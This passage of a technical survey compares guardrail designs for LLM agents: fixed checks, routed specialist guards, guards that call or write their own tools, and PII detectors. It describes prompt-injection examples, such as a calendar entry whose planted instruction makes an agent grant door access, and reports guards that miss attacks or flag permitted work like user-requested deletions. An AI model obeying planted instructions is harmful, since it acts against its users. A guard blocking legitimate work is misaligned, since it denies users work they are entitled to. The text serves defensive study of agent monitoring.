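Cloudera's sequence has no equivalent of the policy manager. Each step passes, masks or blocks by itself, so the rule about names and insults would have to go into the operator's own code.

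If every step can only pass or block a request, the order of the steps does not affect which requests get through. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) confirms this by combining the stored verdicts of three guard models in every possible order. Order did change the number of calls, because a block makes later calls unnecessary. An extra check is useful only if it catches something the others miss. Adding a 9-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter one removed 109 lawful approvals and no incorrect ones, while adding the larger model to the smaller one removed 260 incorrect approvals and only eight lawful ones.

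The order of Cloudera's steps does matter, because its PII step can rewrite the text that later steps read. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a placeholder that replaces each masked item, and an optional setting that still gives the original value to the agent's tools. With this setting on, the payroll assistant's language model could draft an email using only the placeholder, but the email tool would receive the real account number and send it to the accountant.

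Separate steps can also become inconsistent as an organisation grows. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes an older production system that sent drafts through independent services for PII and content moderation. Teams defined a PII leak slightly differently, and engineers had to repeat each fix in several services. A failed check led to manual review or another draft, which added further delay.

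### Choosing checks by written rules

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one request, so running every check at every step is expensive. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (June 2026) introduced an API that lets developers choose which checks to run at each step. The service returns scores, and the developer's software decides what to do with them.

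Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, a guard from Oracle, make the selection automatic with written rules. Each of their specialist checks, or experts, declares when it applies. The experts that run on an event are

E = {gₖ : eligibleₖ(τ, c, Π) = 1},

where τ is the type of event, c its context and Π the operator's policy. One expert looks for attacks in users' messages, another looks for attacks in tool results, and a third asks whether the user's intent supports an action that changes something. The text of the message is not an input to the rule, which makes it hard for an attacker to avoid a check by rewording.

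These three experts alone reduced the share of successful attacks on agents running GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, from 27.1% to 7.8% across six benchmarks. They did less well when the danger depended on the agent's role. In one test, a task about a quiz for a single student grew into a request for every student's individual records, and the experts allowed it. A separate check against a written description of the agent's job blocked it. The request may have got through because the expert on actions skips actions that only read data. Written rules are as easy to inspect as a fixed set of detectors, but they can also leave out a necessary check.

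### Routing to specialists

A learned router chooses a specialist based on the content of the message. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, a guard that works this way. The paper argues that different threats need different judgments, and that training one model on all of them makes the tasks interfere with one another.

RouteGuard divides 15 categories of unsafe content among five experts:

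| Expert | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agent | Unsafe behaviour by agents |
| Cyber | Cyberattacks, copyright violations, sensitive information about organisations and governments |
| Harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, abuse of children or animals |
| Non-violent | Unethical behaviour without violence |
| Social | Hate and harassment, political controversy, misinformation, sexual content |

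The router writes out a set of experts, such as {agent, cyber}. For a message it considers safe, it writes the empty set, and no expert runs. Each chosen expert reads the message separately and lists the violations it finds in its own field. RouteGuard then combines the lists:

V(x) = ⋃ Eᵢ(x), for every expert i in R(x),

where R(x) is the router's choice. If V(x) is empty, the message counts as safe. (A simpler router, in Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, selects one policy per request, so an action that needs several kinds of review needs several requests.)

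Choosing more than one expert is often necessary. In one example, a user asks an agent to fetch the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's front door, and the agent obeys. This violates categories that the agent, cyber and non-violent experts cover.

Each expert is trained to return an empty set for safe messages and for unsafe messages whose violations all belong to other experts. This stops the experts from flagging one another's cases, but it makes routing errors much more serious.

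### How RouteGuard compares with single guards

Mo and colleagues tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a benchmark they assembled from nine existing datasets. GuardZoo has 32,460 conversations, and about half are unsafe. Of the unsafe ones, 35% belong to more than one category. Three language models labelled everything, and people settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed.

The researchers kept two of the nine datasets out of training to test how well each guard handled unfamiliar material. In the results below, the single guards had the same training data as RouteGuard. The last two rows use RouteGuard's experts with a different router. The category score is F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are correct with the share of real violations found.

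| Guard | Accuracy, familiar sources | Category score, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar sources | Category score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 89.0% | 71.8 | 81.5% | 23.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 88.2% | 70.4 | 84.8% | 46.4 |
| RouteGuard, 8-billion router | 89.2% | 72.2 | 87.1% | 53.0 |
| Same experts, GraphRouter | 80.1% | 66.7 | 83.9% | 38.8 |
| Same experts, nearest-neighbour router | 71.3% | 55.4 | 79.5% | 19.3 |

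Routing barely helps on familiar sources. RouteGuard's best accuracy was 89.21%, with a 4-billion-parameter router, and the best single guard reached 89.17%, a difference of about two conversations in a test set of roughly 5,200. Mo and colleagues accept that the advantage is in naming the right category, not in telling safe from unsafe.

The gains on unfamiliar sources are larger but need a closer look. RouteGuard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3, yet their F1 scores for detecting unsafe messages were almost equal, at 66.3 and 66.1. If E is the share of all messages that a guard gets wrong and F is its F1 score as a fraction, the share of messages that it correctly flags is

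TP = F × E / (2(1 − F)).

This gives 14.9% of the 6,663 conversations (about 990) for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7% (about 850) for RouteGuard. RouteGuard therefore missed around 140 more unsafe conversations but made around 300 fewer false blocks.

With the same five experts, accuracy on familiar sources ranged from 71% to 89% depending on which router chose among them, so a system with good specialists can lose much of their benefit if its router is poor.

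### When the router errs

If the router classifies an unsafe message as safe, the guard allows it without running any expert. If the router picks the wrong expert, that expert will usually return an empty set, as it was trained to do, and the guard again allows the message. If the message has several violations and the router picks only one of the right experts, the guard can still classify it as unsafe but will probably report an incomplete list of violations. Sending a safe message to an expert is a less serious error, because the expert can still return an empty set.

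For a violation in a single field, the guard therefore has to succeed twice:

P(caught) ≈ P(right expert chosen) × P(expert flags it | chosen).

If each step works 95% of the time, the guard catches about 90% of violations. This estimate leaves out violations that the wrong expert occasionally flags by accident.

Mo and colleagues also tried five experts that were each trained on all 15 categories. With a small router, running two of these generalists gave a slightly better category score than RouteGuard, but with a larger router the specialists did better. A plausible reason is that when the router picks the wrong expert, a generalist can still detect the violation, while a specialist has been trained to ignore it.

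Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, give a mathematical account of this for a simpler system, which sends easy messages to a small guard and hard ones to a large guard. Let I be 1 when the router picks the large guard and 0 otherwise, and let t be the choice of a perfect router. Write ℓ_L and ℓ_S for the two guards' losses, which measure how wrong their predictions are. The extra loss from imperfect routing is

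E[(I − t)(ℓ_L − ℓ_S)] ≤ M × √P(I ≠ t), where M = √E[(ℓ_L − ℓ_S)²].

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, a standard bound on the average of a product. It means the damage from misrouting depends on how often the router errs and how much the guards differ. If two guards nearly always agree, M is small and misrouting does little harm. RouteGuard's experts disagree by design, so the same reasoning suggests that each routing error does more harm there.

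On one test set, Lee and colleagues' small guard had an F1 score of 0.67 and their large guard 0.71. Perfect routing, which uses the large guard only where it is right and the small one is wrong, would have scored 0.81 while sending the large guard just 5% of messages. Averaged over six test sets, their actual router performed about as well as the large guard alone while sending it 20% of messages. The router's F1 score for recognising the hard messages was only about 0.50.

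### What each design saves and loses

A router has to read every message, so it saves computation only if it costs less than the checks it avoids. Let c_r be the router's cost, cᵢ the cost of expert i, and pᵢ the share of messages that reach that expert. A fixed set costs Σcᵢ per message and a routed one costs c_r + Σpᵢcᵢ. Routing is cheaper when

c_r < Σ(1 − pᵢ)cᵢ.

RouteGuard's five experts have 0.6 billion parameters each, or 3 billion in total. If parameters are a rough measure of computation, its 4-billion and 8-billion routers each use more than running all five experts on every message. A 0.6-billion router would save computation if it chose fewer than four experts on average. But with that router, RouteGuard was less accurate at telling safe messages from unsafe ones than a single guard of the same size (86.3% against 87.4%). Mo and colleagues did not report results for running all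 five experts on every message, so it is unclear how much the router contributes. Routing makes more sense when the specialists need more computation or time, as large models and slow searches do.

Routed guards are fairly easy to extend. Mo and colleagues added threats one field at a time. For each field, they trained a new expert, left the others unchanged and updated the router on 20% of the data. Single guards that learned the same fields in sequence became worse at naming categories. A fixed set of detectors is even easier to extend because it has no router to update.

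A fixed set also leaves more complete records. Every detector has a result for every message, so an operator can test a new policy on last month's results without running the detectors again. After a miss, the operator can see whether a detector failed or the policy did not act on its result. A routed guard has no results from the experts it skipped, so its records don't show whether one of them would have caught the problem. An operator could estimate how much the routing misses by running every expert on a random sample of traffic, which would take some extra compute.

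Both designs are limited because they choose all their checks before any results are available. In the payroll case, the accountant's status matters only if the email contains account numbers. A fixed set has to look up the recipient of every email, even harmless ones, while a router has to predict from the email whether the lookup will be needed. An operator can write some follow-ups in advance, such as "if there are account numbers, check the recipient". But if the lookup shows that the accountant is approved for only one of the employer's subsidiaries, the guard also needs to check which subsidiary the new starters work for. Neither design can run that check unless somebody anticipated it.

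## Guardrails that choose their own tools

A guard can follow up on results that nobody anticipated if it picks each check after reading the result of the last one. The usual way to build such a guard is to give a language model a set of tools and run it in a loop:

```
read the proposed action and the policy
evidence = nothing
repeat up to 10 times:
    list the facts the policy depends on that the evidence leaves open
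    if the list is empty, or no tool could settle anything on it:
        stop
    choose a tool, run it, and add its result to the evidence
give a verdict from the action, the policy and the evidence
```

Ghosh and colleagues set the limit of ten for CompAgent, their image guardrail. Its planning model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result, a cycle known as ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting").

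For the payroll email, the loop might run like this at employer A:

1. The guard looks up A's rule, which allows account numbers to go only to an approved accountant.
2. The PII detector finds five account numbers in the summary.
3. The list of approved recipients includes the accountant, but only for A's northern subsidiary.
4. The employee records show that two of the five new starters work for the southern subsidiary.
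5. Nothing is left to find out, so the guard blocks the email or redacts those two account numbers.

The fourth step did not have to be written in advance, though someone had to give the guard access to the employee records. If the detector had found no account numbers, the guard would have stopped after two calls.

### When another call is worth making

Each call costs time and money, so the guard needs some way to decide when it has enough evidence. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the action is forbidden. If a miss costs m and a false block costs b, the better of the two verdicts has an expected cost of

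L(p) = min(pm, (1 − p)b).

A tool's result r changes the probability from p to pᵣ. If the call itself costs c, it is worth making when

L(p) − E[L(pᵣ)] > c.

In the earlier payroll example, 30% of the identical emails were forbidden, and a miss did ten times as much damage as a false block. With b = 1 and m = 10, L(0.3) = min(3, 0.7) = 0.7. A lookup that settles the question reduces this loss to zero, so it is worth up to 0.7. If the PII detector has found no account numbers and the chance of a violation is only 0.1%, then L(0.001) = min(0.01, 0.999) = 0.01, and the same lookup is worth one-seventieth as much. A guardrail with a fixed set of detectors runs the lookup in both cases.

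L is concave, so E[L(pᵣ)] is never greater than L(p). Apart from the resources the call uses, a guard that interprets every result correctly therefore can't do worse on average by calling a tool, but real guards sometimes misinterpret results and do worse.

CompAgent's planning model makes a judgment rather than a calculation, based on which parts of the policy still lack evidence, what each tool can do and the earlier results.

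### What a tool description has to contain

A guard without special training must decide whether to call a tool based only on the tool's description. Ghosh and colleagues include each tool's inputs, outputs, capabilities and failure modes in its description.

A description of the payroll guard's recipient lookup could read: "Checks whether the current employer has approved an outside recipient. Takes an email address. Returns approved, not approved or unknown, and the subsidiaries that the approval covers. Results can be up to a day out of date." If the description left out the subsidiaries, the guard might treat "approved" as a complete answer and decide one step too early. If it left out the delay, nothing would prompt the guard to check for a contract that ended this morning.

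A tool's description can also instruct the guard when to call it. *AGrail* describes its file-system tool as one that inspects files and permissions, and lets the guard decide when to use it. But its description of the web-form tool requires the guard to call that tool whenever a page asks for the user's data. Because a model can overlook an instruction, a check that must always run is safer in ordinary code.

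### Writing the check as a program

In *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this idea, the guard writes a new program for each case. The guard is a language model that is given the operator's rules, a record of what the protected agent has done and a list of functions to call. It writes a plan and then turns it into code, with similar past cases as examples. Running the code produces the verdict.

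In GuardAgent's hospital example, an administrator asks an agent for a patient's lab results, and the agent's query uses a database called "lab". The guard's program compares the databases in the query with those administrators may use. "Lab" is not among them, so the guard denies the request and gives the database as the reason.

Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 316 hospital requests from physicians, nurses and administrators, and it judged over 98% of them correctly. On 200 web tasks with six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driving licence, its accuracy was over 83%.

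Code suits these rules because it compares two lists exactly, while a language model may overlook an entry. But the rules GuardAgent receives already specify who may use which database, so a careful reader would find everything the program finds. GuardAgent also writes the whole program before running any of it. The program can contain branches, but the guard can't add a new check in response to a surprising result.

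### Choosing the checks for each action

AGrail (February 2025) generates its own safety checks for each proposed action, using the same language model in two roles. The Analyzer lists the checks, starting from any that the guard has stored for similar actions. The Executor then goes through the list and, for each check, can delete it as unnecessary, answer it by reasoning or call a tool. If any check finds a danger, the guard blocks the action.

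The main example in *AGrail* is an agent that moves a file to a place where another file with the same name already exists. With invented file names, the guard handles it like this:

1. **The agent proposes a command.** The user has asked it to move "budget.txt" into a folder called "archive". On Linux, the ordinary command for this replaces any file of the same name without asking.
2. **The Analyzer looks for stored checks.** It searches under a general description, such as "move a file to another folder", so that checks from one file move can help with the next.
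3. **The Analyzer writes the list.** One check asks whether the action matches the user's request. Another asks whether the move would destroy existing data.
4. **The Executor answers the first check by reasoning.** The user did ask for this move.
5. **The Executor calls a tool for the second.** The tool has one language model write a short Python program that looks for "archive/budget.txt", and another model correct any bugs. The program runs on the agent's computer and finds the file.
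6. **The guard blocks the command** and stores the useful checks for next time.

On a computer with no such file in the folder, the same command would be harmless, so a guard that reads only the request and the command faces the same problem as with employers A and B. (The folder-renaming test mentioned earlier is less sound. On Linux, that command would put one folder inside the other and overwrite nothing.)

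Because AGrail stores its checks, it improves with use but starts out weaker. In a test with 80 attacks on web agents, AGrail running on GPT-4o let through seven, all among the first 30 cases.

### Learning to skip a tool

CompAgent and AGrail both let a general model decide which tools to call. On one test set, CompAgent used its tools in 95 different sequences. It almost always began by summarizing the image, and it called LlavaGuard, an image-safety classifier, on nearly every image. Its use of other tools varied more. It called ICM Assistant, another safety model, on 68% of the unsafe images and 29% of the safe ones, and an object detector on 57% of the unsafe images and 90% of the safe ones.

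Smaller models tend to be worse at choosing tools, but can learn from examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MCoT*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to moderate posts that combine text and images. It has three tools, which read text in an image, describe the image and detect objects. One version always uses all three. Another learned from conversations that follow a written rule:

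- If the model can classify the post correctly without tools, it calls none.
- Otherwise, it asks for a description of the image.
- It also calls the text reader if there is writing over the image, and the object detector if the image contains more than five objects.

On 3,781 Twitter posts, the selective version made about one call per post, compared with three for the other version. Making fewer calls reduced the running time from 1.67 to 0.86 seconds, but accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.4%.

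The selective version learned to imitate a rule that people wrote, and the rule may not be the best one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, could in principle teach it which tools to call by rewarding each correct verdict and penalizing each call. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on the version that always uses every tool, so it could not teach the model when to skip one.

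### How much the tools add

In their creators' tests, most of these guards beat a model used alone. But besides tools, they add longer reasoning, extra model calls, stored examples or training, any of which could explain the improvement. Comparing a guard with the same model used alone at least rules out the choice of model as an explanation.

*AGrail* does this on Safe-OS, a benchmark of 100 cases for agents that operate a computer. In an environment attack, the action looks harmless but is dangerous because of what is on the computer, as with the file move.

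| Guard | Permitted actions allowed | Sabotage missed | Planted instructions missed | Environment attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 50.0% | 0% | 14.3% | 20% |
| AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 3.8% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 52.4% | 7.7% | 61.9% | 15% |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 95.6% | 4.0% | 0% | 10% |

(The introduction to *AGrail* swaps the 3.8% and the 5%. There were 20 environment attacks, so one miss is 5%, as in the table.)

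The file-system tool should help most against environment attacks, where AGrail reduced misses from four to one with Claude and from three to two with GPT-4o. These counts are too small to support a strong conclusion. The models on their own also did better than one might expect of guards that couldn't look at the disk, probably because they blocked about half of everything.

The larger gains are in permitted actions and planted instructions. In *AGrail*'s worked examples, the guard stops sabotage and planted instructions by reasoning alone and calls the tool only for an environment attack, so most of the improvement in the table probably comes from the lists of checks. *AGrail* does not test the guard with its tools removed, so the table can't confirm this.

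Two other results in *AGrail* are consistent with this. AGrail had no tools on the web tasks from *GuardAgent*, yet storing checks raised its accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 95.6% to 99.1%. It did have a specialised tool in a test of hidden form fields that collect a user's data, but the results were mixed. With Claude, it missed 6% of one type of attack, compared with 40% for the model alone, but both missed 28% of another type. With GPT-4o, AGrail missed 26% of the second type, compared with 16% for the model alone.

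CompAgent offers a clearer comparison, because Ghosh and colleagues ran it on five models and also tested each model without tools. These are the F1 scores for finding unsafe images on LlavaGuard's own dataset of 1,290 images:

| Model | Alone | In CompAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.42 | 0.79 |
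| Claude Opus 4 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Every model improved by at least 0.32 with tools, and the models that did better alone also did better with tools. These gains are weaker evidence for tools than they look, because one of the tools, LlavaGuard, was trained on similar data and scores 0.91 on this dataset by itself. Using LlavaGuard's answer every time, without the planner, would have beaten three of the five versions of CompAgent, even though those three had that answer available. Extra evidence can therefore make a guard perform worse if the guard weighs it badly.

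The results on UnsafeBench, a second set of 2,037 images, are more informative because no tool is as dominant there. Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 scored 0.54 alone and 0.76 in CompAgent, compared with 0.66 for LlavaGuard and 0.63 for a system that sent images to fixed groups of tools. Choosing tools step by step seems to have helped. But Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.71 without any tools, so changing the model would have brought most of the gain.

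Ghosh and colleagues also removed tools one group at a time. Without the tools that summarise images, for example, CompAgent's F1 score on the LlavaGuard dataset fell from 0.93 to 0.68. These figures are hard to rely on. Without the object, face and text detectors, the reported precision is 0.69, recall 0.74 and accuracy 0.87, but given the dataset's share of unsafe images, that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 0.76. The researchers may have tested the removals on a different set of images, in which case the drops are not comparable with the main result.

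For the small moderation model, training mattered far more than tools. On the Twitter posts, the untrained model scored 39.5%. Ordinary training on labelled examples, without worked reasoning, raised this to 62.6%. Training on reasoning that used the tools' results gave 65.5%, about three points more than ordinary training, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of longer reasoning. The selective version scored 63.4%, less than one point above ordinary training, and takes several times as long to run as a model that answers directly.

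These experiments are limited evidence about the payroll guard because image descriptions and lists of detected objects come from an image the main model can already see. In Ray's terms, such tools add no information, so they should become less useful as models improve. A lookup in the employer's records does add information, as does AGrail's file-system tool, but the decisive test of AGrail's tool had only 20 cases.

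### Checks that raise false alarms

A guard that writes its own list of questions can also ask too many. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, tested AGrail on commands from three agents that operate a computer, each built on a different small model. Luo also led the work on AGrail. The guards had to judge individual steps, since a harmless step can be part of a harmful task. The table shows how often some of them were right:

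| Guard | Llama agent | Qwen agent | Gemma agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 78.0% | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 82.1% | 85.2% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 93.0% | 82.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 96.2% | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 88.4% |

AGrail improved on GPT-4o by between 4 and 17 percentage points, but in most cases newer models did better without AGrail, as did Llama Guard 4, a plain classifier with 12 billion parameters. The harmful steps here were mostly commands that directly carry out an attack, such as installing a backdoor. A capable model can recognise these from the text, so a guard gains little by looking anything up.

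Luo and colleagues then examined AGrail's errors on the 236 steps from the Qwen agent and found mostly false alarms. The guard often flagged ordinary work that resembled an attack. The groups below overlap, because one step can fit several descriptions:

| What AGrail got wrong | Steps |
|---|---|
| Flagged harmless reading of logs or error messages | 15 |
| Flagged ordinary listing or counting of files | 15 |
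| Flagged the deletion of files that the user wanted deleted | 13 |
| Flagged harmless actions that mentioned administrator accounts or tools | 6 |
| Flagged a step in which the agent refused or did nothing harmful | 3 |
| Missed harm that was spread across several pieces of code | 2 |

Luo and colleagues trace the false alarms to AGrail's stored checks, which include many broad warnings about deletion, scripts, permissions and system settings. These warnings are useful when an agent is attacking a computer, but they don't distinguish an attack from routine maintenance. The Executor is supposed to delete checks that block legitimate actions, but it evidently left too many of them in place.

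The imbalance may be smaller than this audit suggests. An accuracy of 85.17% on 236 steps means 35 errors. Writing TP for the number of harmful steps that the guard caught,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + 35).

The published F1 score of 78.76% then gives about 65 true positives. The test contained 78 harmful steps, so AGrail missed about 13 of them and raised about 22 false alarms. Most errors are still false alarms, but AGrail missed many more harmful steps than the two in the audit.

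AGrail raised far fewer false alarms on the earlier Safe-OS test, where it allowed 95.6% of permitted actions. But that test had only 27 ordinary tasks, and the AGrail team designed it alongside the guard, so the newer result probably better predicts how AGrail would perform on unfamiliar work.

For a tool-calling guard, the important failure here is omitting a necessary question from its list of open questions. Deleting a file is safe if the user asked to delete it, which a guard can check by comparing the command with the request. A guard that treats all deletion as dangerous won't make this comparison, however good its tools are.

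### Guards that write their own tools

AGrail stores its checks as text, and its file-system tool writes a new program whenever it runs. EVOLVE, a newer guard, keeps the programs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built it from several language-model agents that work in turn:

1. **Analysis.** The first agent names the risk in a proposed action and decides whether the guard needs a tool. If so, it writes one as a Python function that returns "true" for a danger and "false" otherwise.
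2. **Reuse.** The second looks for a similar tool in the library and, if there is one, merges the two.
3. **Execution.** The third runs the tool in an isolated container. Where no suitable container exists, a language model predicts what the tool would return.
4. **Audit.** The fourth inspects the tool for security flaws and repairs it up to three times. Tools that still fail do not enter the library. This agent also gives the final verdict on the action.

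Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks with four underlying models. Its F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.92 in all 12 combinations, and it beat AGrail, GuardAgent and two other guards in each. Its lead was largest on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, where AGrail scored between 0.18 and 0.50. AGrail's default checks concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they may be poorly suited to requests that involve fraud or harassment.

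The tool library grew from 21 tools to 84 on one group of cases, and by the end the guard was adapting an old tool about 82% of the time. But reuse contributed little to accuracy. When Yang and colleagues removed the second agent, so that the guard wrote every tool from scratch, F1 on another test fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Replacing the first agent's open-ended analysis with a fixed list of risks reduced F1 to 0.64.

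To measure what the tools themselves add, Yang and colleagues froze the library and tested GPT-4o with and without it on 252 cases. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 78.2%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases caught, out of 155 | 152 | 153 |
| Safe cases wrongly flagged, out of 97 | 91 | 53 |
| Average model calls per case | 1 | 3.24 |

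GPT-4o on its own flagged almost everything, so it was easy to improve on. The library removed 38 false alarms, but the guard still flagged more than half of the safe cases. It made over three times as many model calls, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o would have improved as much with three calls and no tools. The guard also appears to have written the library's tools from the same 252 cases it was tested on, so the result doesn't show how well they would work on new cases.

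EVOLVE's tools are also limited to two pieces of text, the user's request and the proposed action. One published example looks for phrases such as "bypass security" and "violate policy", and for attempts to move files to a "public folder" or "external storage". It can't check who has access to the folder. A payroll tool of this kind could detect account numbers in an email, but it couldn't check whether the accountant is approved. It would probably do poorly on cases that depend on hidden organisational facts, as Wu and Gong's pattern matcher did.

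### Flaws in the guard's own code

A guard that writes its own tools can introduce security weaknesses. Yang and colleagues checked EVOLVE's new tools for ten common kinds, including code that lets an attacker run commands and code that stores private data unprotected. The instructions for writing tools had listed all ten as things to avoid, but over 20% of the new tools had at least one, whether the underlying model was DeepSeek or GPT-4o. Among the tools GPT-4o wrote for smart-home devices, 50% had at least one.

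In one case, a user asked an agent to analyse their genetic data for the risk of Alzheimer's disease and share the results with their doctor. The guard wrote a tool to protect this data, but the tool copied sensitive information into a log file, where anyone with access to the log could have read it. The audit led to a new version that anonymised the data first.

Language models did the auditing, so Yang and colleagues also had four security researchers inspect random samples of tools without seeing the models' verdicts. For each benchmark, the researchers inspected 120 tools from before the audit and 120 from after it. They found weaknesses in 21% to 27% of the tools before the audit and 6% to 8% afterwards, and agreed with the models on at least 90% of tools. The audit clearly helps, but the number of flawed tools left still grows with the library. If 7% remain flawed, a library of 84 tools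 contains about six flawed ones, and the guard may use each one many times or merge it into others.

EVOLVE's container limits the damage that a faulty tool can do, but it also separates the tool from files and records that a context check may need. AGrail instead runs its newly written programs on the computer the agent is using. This lets it find a file that the agent is about to overwrite, but a badly written check could change or delete something there. For lookups that a guard needs often, such as the list of approved accountants, an operator can avoid this trade-off by having people write and review one read-only tool.

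## PII detectors

People can build and review a PII detector once, then use it in many guards. The detector reads a text and returns a list of findings, each with a span (where the item starts and ends) and a type, such as "phone number". Many detectors add a confidence between 0 and 1. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, is a typical example. Given the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", it reports a private person at characters 0 to 10 and a private address at characters 20 to 30.

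A guard that only blocks could work from the PII types alone, but one that redacts also needs accurate spans, because a span that ends too early leaves part of an address visible.

### Patterns and checksums

Some PII has a fixed form. A US social security number, for example, is usually written as three digits, then two, then four. A program can search for that form with a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. But other numbers can fit the same patterns, so a search for card numbers may also find 16-digit order numbers.

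For payment cards, a checksum called the Luhn test removes most of these false matches:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If the result is more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Payment companies publish numbers for testing software, and 5555 5555 5555 4444 is one of them:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 4 4 4 4 |
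| After steps 1 and 2 | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 8 4 8 4 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The total is 60, so the number passes. If somebody mistypes the last digit as 5, the total is 61 and the number fails. The test catches any single wrong digit, because steps 1 and 2 turn the ten possible digits into ten different digits.

One in ten random 16-digit numbers still passes the checksum, so a well-designed detector also looks for nearby words such as "card". The test card passes too, although it belongs to nobody, because the checksum does not check whether an account exists, only whether the number has the right form.

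Bank account numbers are harder to recognise than card numbers because their formats differ from country to country. *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (Asthana, Mahindru and colleagues, 2025) compared the detector in IBM's OneShield with three others on about 1,500 examples that IBM had labelled. OneShield's F1 score was 0.95 on card numbers and 0.73 on bank accounts. Microsoft's open-source Presidio scored 0.99 and 0.79, and Amazon Comprehend 0.96 and 0.66. The third, StarPII, has no score for either type. The bank account scores are the relevant ones for a payroll guard.

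Patterns can also overlap. *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM's pattern for German phone numbers overlapped with the one for Aadhaar numbers, which identify residents of India. OneShield uses the surrounding words to tell them apart, because the digits alone aren't enough.

### Labelling names and addresses

No pattern describes a name. "Smith" is part of a person's name in "John Smith is attending a meeting" but not in "Smith's Bakery offers discounts". Detectors therefore use a model that reads the whole passage and labels each token, which is a word or a piece of one. If every word in the earlier sentence is one token, Privacy Filter's labels are:

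| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin person | end person | outside | outside | begin address | inside address | end address |

Privacy Filter labels each token either "outside" or with one of eight types of PII and one of four positions (begin, inside, end, and single for an item of one token), which makes 33 possible labels. The model scores all 33 for every token, then uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, to find the highest-scoring valid sequence. Picking the best label for each token separately could give an impossible sequence, such as "begin person" followed directly by "outside". An operator can adjust the scoring to make spans start more readily and run longer, so that the filter finds more PII but also redacts more harmless text.

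OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on a large synthetic benchmark in six languages and measured an F1 score of 0.96 for individual tokens and 0.93 for exact span matches.

In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) introduce a small model that detects PII and assigns safety labels in a single pass, so an operator doesn't have to run two models. Its main version has 147 million parameters and averaged an F1 score of 73.8 on five safety tests, compared with 75.3 for the far larger Llama Guard 3. Rules find phone, card and tax numbers, and the model finds names and addresses.

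Minko and colleagues tested it on invented messages in Russian. A finding counted only if its start, end and type all matched the reference. These are the F1 scores before and after a program merged neighbouring spans and translated the model's labels into the benchmark's:

| Model | Names, before | Names, after | Addresses, before | Addresses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, main version | 74.6 | 75.7 | 0.5 | 65.9 |
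| GLiNER Guard, version with stored labels | 63.7 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni, a larger version | 83.1 | 52.3 | 6.6 | 54.6 |
| GLiNER2 Multi, a general model | 85.2 | 60.6 | 5.2 | 52.1 |

The models scored near zero on addresses because they usually tagged the street, the city and the flat number separately, while the benchmark labelled the whole address as one span. A guard that only needs to detect whether a message contains an address could have used the separate pieces.

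Post-processing made the two larger models much worse at names. Minko and colleagues suggest that these models split names into fragments. That doesn't fully explain the drop, because fragments would also have lowered the strict scores before post-processing. The merging program may suit the smaller models' output better. Operators should test the whole pipeline, because the model that was best at names on its own came third after post-processing.

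### Which findings matter

Once it has a list of findings, the guard needs a rule for reacting to them. *vLLM Semantic Router* gives a simple one. Write each finding as (i, j, ℓ, c), where i and j mark the span, ℓ is the type and c is the confidence. With a threshold θ and an allow-list A of permitted types, the rule fires if there is at least one finding for which

c ≥ θ and ℓ ∉ A.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and a clinic's allow-list contains only names. A name detected with confidence 0.99 does not fire the rule, because names are on the list. A social security number fires it at confidence 0.9 but not at 0.6. A public chatbot could use the same detector with an empty allow-list, so that any type of PII can fire the rule. One deployment can also apply a different rule to each kind of request.

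An allow-list treats all PII of the same type alike, so it can't allow the phone number on a company's press page while blocking an employee's private number.

OneShield tries to make this distinction by scoring how sensitive each finding is in its context. It uses three levels:

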